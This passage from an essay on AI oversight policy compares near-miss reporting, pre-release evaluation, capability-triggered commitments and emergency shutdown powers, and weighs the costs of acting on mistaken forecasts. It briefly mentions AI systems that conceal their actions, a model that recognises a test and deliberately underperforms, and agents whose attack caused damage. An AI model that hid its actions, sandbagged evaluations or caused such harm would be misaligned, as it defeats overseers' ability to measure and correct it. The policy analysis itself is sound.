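Supporters of incident-based oversight can respond by making it more sensitive, or by adding rules that apply before an incident occurs. The main proposals differ in what triggers them.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Is it still incident-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | An event that could have caused harm | Yes |
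| Evaluation before release | A developer's plan to release a model | No |
| Commitments triggered by capabilities | A test result | No, unless incidents are also triggers |
| Emergency powers | An official's decision | Only if the law requires an incident first |

Reporting near misses gives investigators more warnings. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, people also reported events a tenth as severe, so that S/s rose to 10,000. With a at 0.5 and one in ten detected, the expected number of warnings would rise from three to about ten, and the chance of having none would fall from 25% to 9%. This helps only if the near misses resemble the catastrophe and someone acts on them. Near-miss reporting helps little with systems that conceal their actions, because a near miss is easier to hide than a crash.

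Evaluation before release can find a danger without anybody getting hurt, much as the researchers who tested DNA screening found a gap before any known misuse. But CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) reports that such evaluation doesn't always predict how a model will behave in the real world. It would also have come too late for Hugging Face, since OpenAI was still testing the main model. To prevent a repeat, somebody would have to assess models before a developer gives them tools or runs risky tests, not just before release.

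Commitments triggered by capabilities are a compromise between acting on forecasts and waiting for harm. A developer or government agrees in advance to put certain protections in place if a model can do some specified dangerous thing. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does. A comment that AAP carried alongside the International AI Safety Report lists such "if-then" commitments among the practical ways to reduce serious failures. The "blueprint" that Bommasani and colleagues proposed would similarly match possible conditions, either a measured capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses.

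The trigger has to leave time for the response. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs nine months to build the protections. A model could pass the trigger just after a test, and a year could go by before the protections were ready. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in that year. If agents became dangerous once they could handle 40-hour tasks, the trigger should be set at five-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 89 days, it should be set at about two hours and 20 minutes. A lower trigger is safer, but it would also hold back more models that turn out to be harmless.

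These commitments depend on the quality of the tests behind them. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, and a test for hacking wouldn't detect skill at persuasion. Whoever sets the triggers also has to guess which abilities will matter. If the commitment is voluntary, the developer can rewrite it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which links safeguards to measured capabilities. An incident can therefore expose weaknesses in a rule that was meant to trigger safeguards before any incident occurred.

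Emergency powers, such as the shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act, would shorten the response the most, because officials wouldn't have to wait for an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in December that the government should treat AI development as a national emergency, wants to go further. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, whether or not an incident had occurred. A shutdown order can stop a model on a company's own servers, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Officials also need a reason to use emergency powers, and without reports from developers they might not learn of a problem in time.

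Combining these approaches would be sensible because they fail in different ways. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a similar argument about people who use AI agents. Someone whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having an agent. Baum and colleagues suggest that the user set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and then revise them after inspecting what the agent did. A regulator could likewise revise its tests and triggers using reports of the incidents that come to light, although its first set of rules would still rest partly on forecasts.

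### Acting on a forecast that turns out to be wrong

Kolt and colleagues give the strongest economic argument for acting early. When harm spreads from one system to others, each delay multiplies the damage, while the cost of a precaution often grows only linearly. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when governments know least. For AI, they suggest that a regulator might tighten safety standards based on a test's interim results instead of waiting for the final ones.

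Suppose a fault causes $1 million of damage at first and the total doubles every week. After ten weeks it reaches just over $1 billion. A precaution that costs $5 million a week would cost $50 million over the same period, so it is worth taking if the alarm is real. But regulators don't know which alarms are real. If only one in 100 is, acting on 100 alarms costs $5 billion and prevents a loss of about $1 billion. In this example, acting on every alarm pays only if at least about one in 20 is real. Kolt and colleagues limit their argument to risks that are likely to spread quickly, such as a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure.

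The harm a precaution does can also be hard to measure. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the US government tried to restrict encryption because criminals could use it. The government controlled exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. If the restrictions had lasted, the loss would have grown with every business that depended on secure payments, and most people would never have known about it.

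Another of their examples is a Senate bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who had knowingly helped a crime. Politicians are more likely to act on a forecast made just after a disaster than on one made without any evidence, but it can be just as unreliable.

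Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction needs an especially good justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The second condition fits a company whose product a criminal misuses. It is a weaker objection to restricting OpenAI after July, because OpenAI ran the agents that did the damage and could have stopped them. Their essay came out two months before the attack and deals mainly with misuse.

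A mistaken restriction can also make AI less safe. If only a few companies were allowed to build advanced models, many products would rely on the same models and share their weaknesses, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread among them in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have enough access to study the models closely, so outsiders would find fewer problems and the government would have less evidence that its forecast had been wrong.

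Underestimating a danger could do far more harm than overestimating it, and nobody could correct the mistake after an irreversible event. This justifies acting on weaker evidence when the possible harm is permanent, but it can't justify every precaution, because almost any technology might have some tiny chance of causing a disaster. The argument is strongest for measures that are easy to reverse, such as keeping a risky test off the internet for a month, and weakest for a permanent ban.

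Officials could limit the harm from mistaken emergency restrictions by giving them an expiry date and publishing the evidence behind them. They would then need stronger evidence to renew an order. However, a small developer might go out of business before the order expired.
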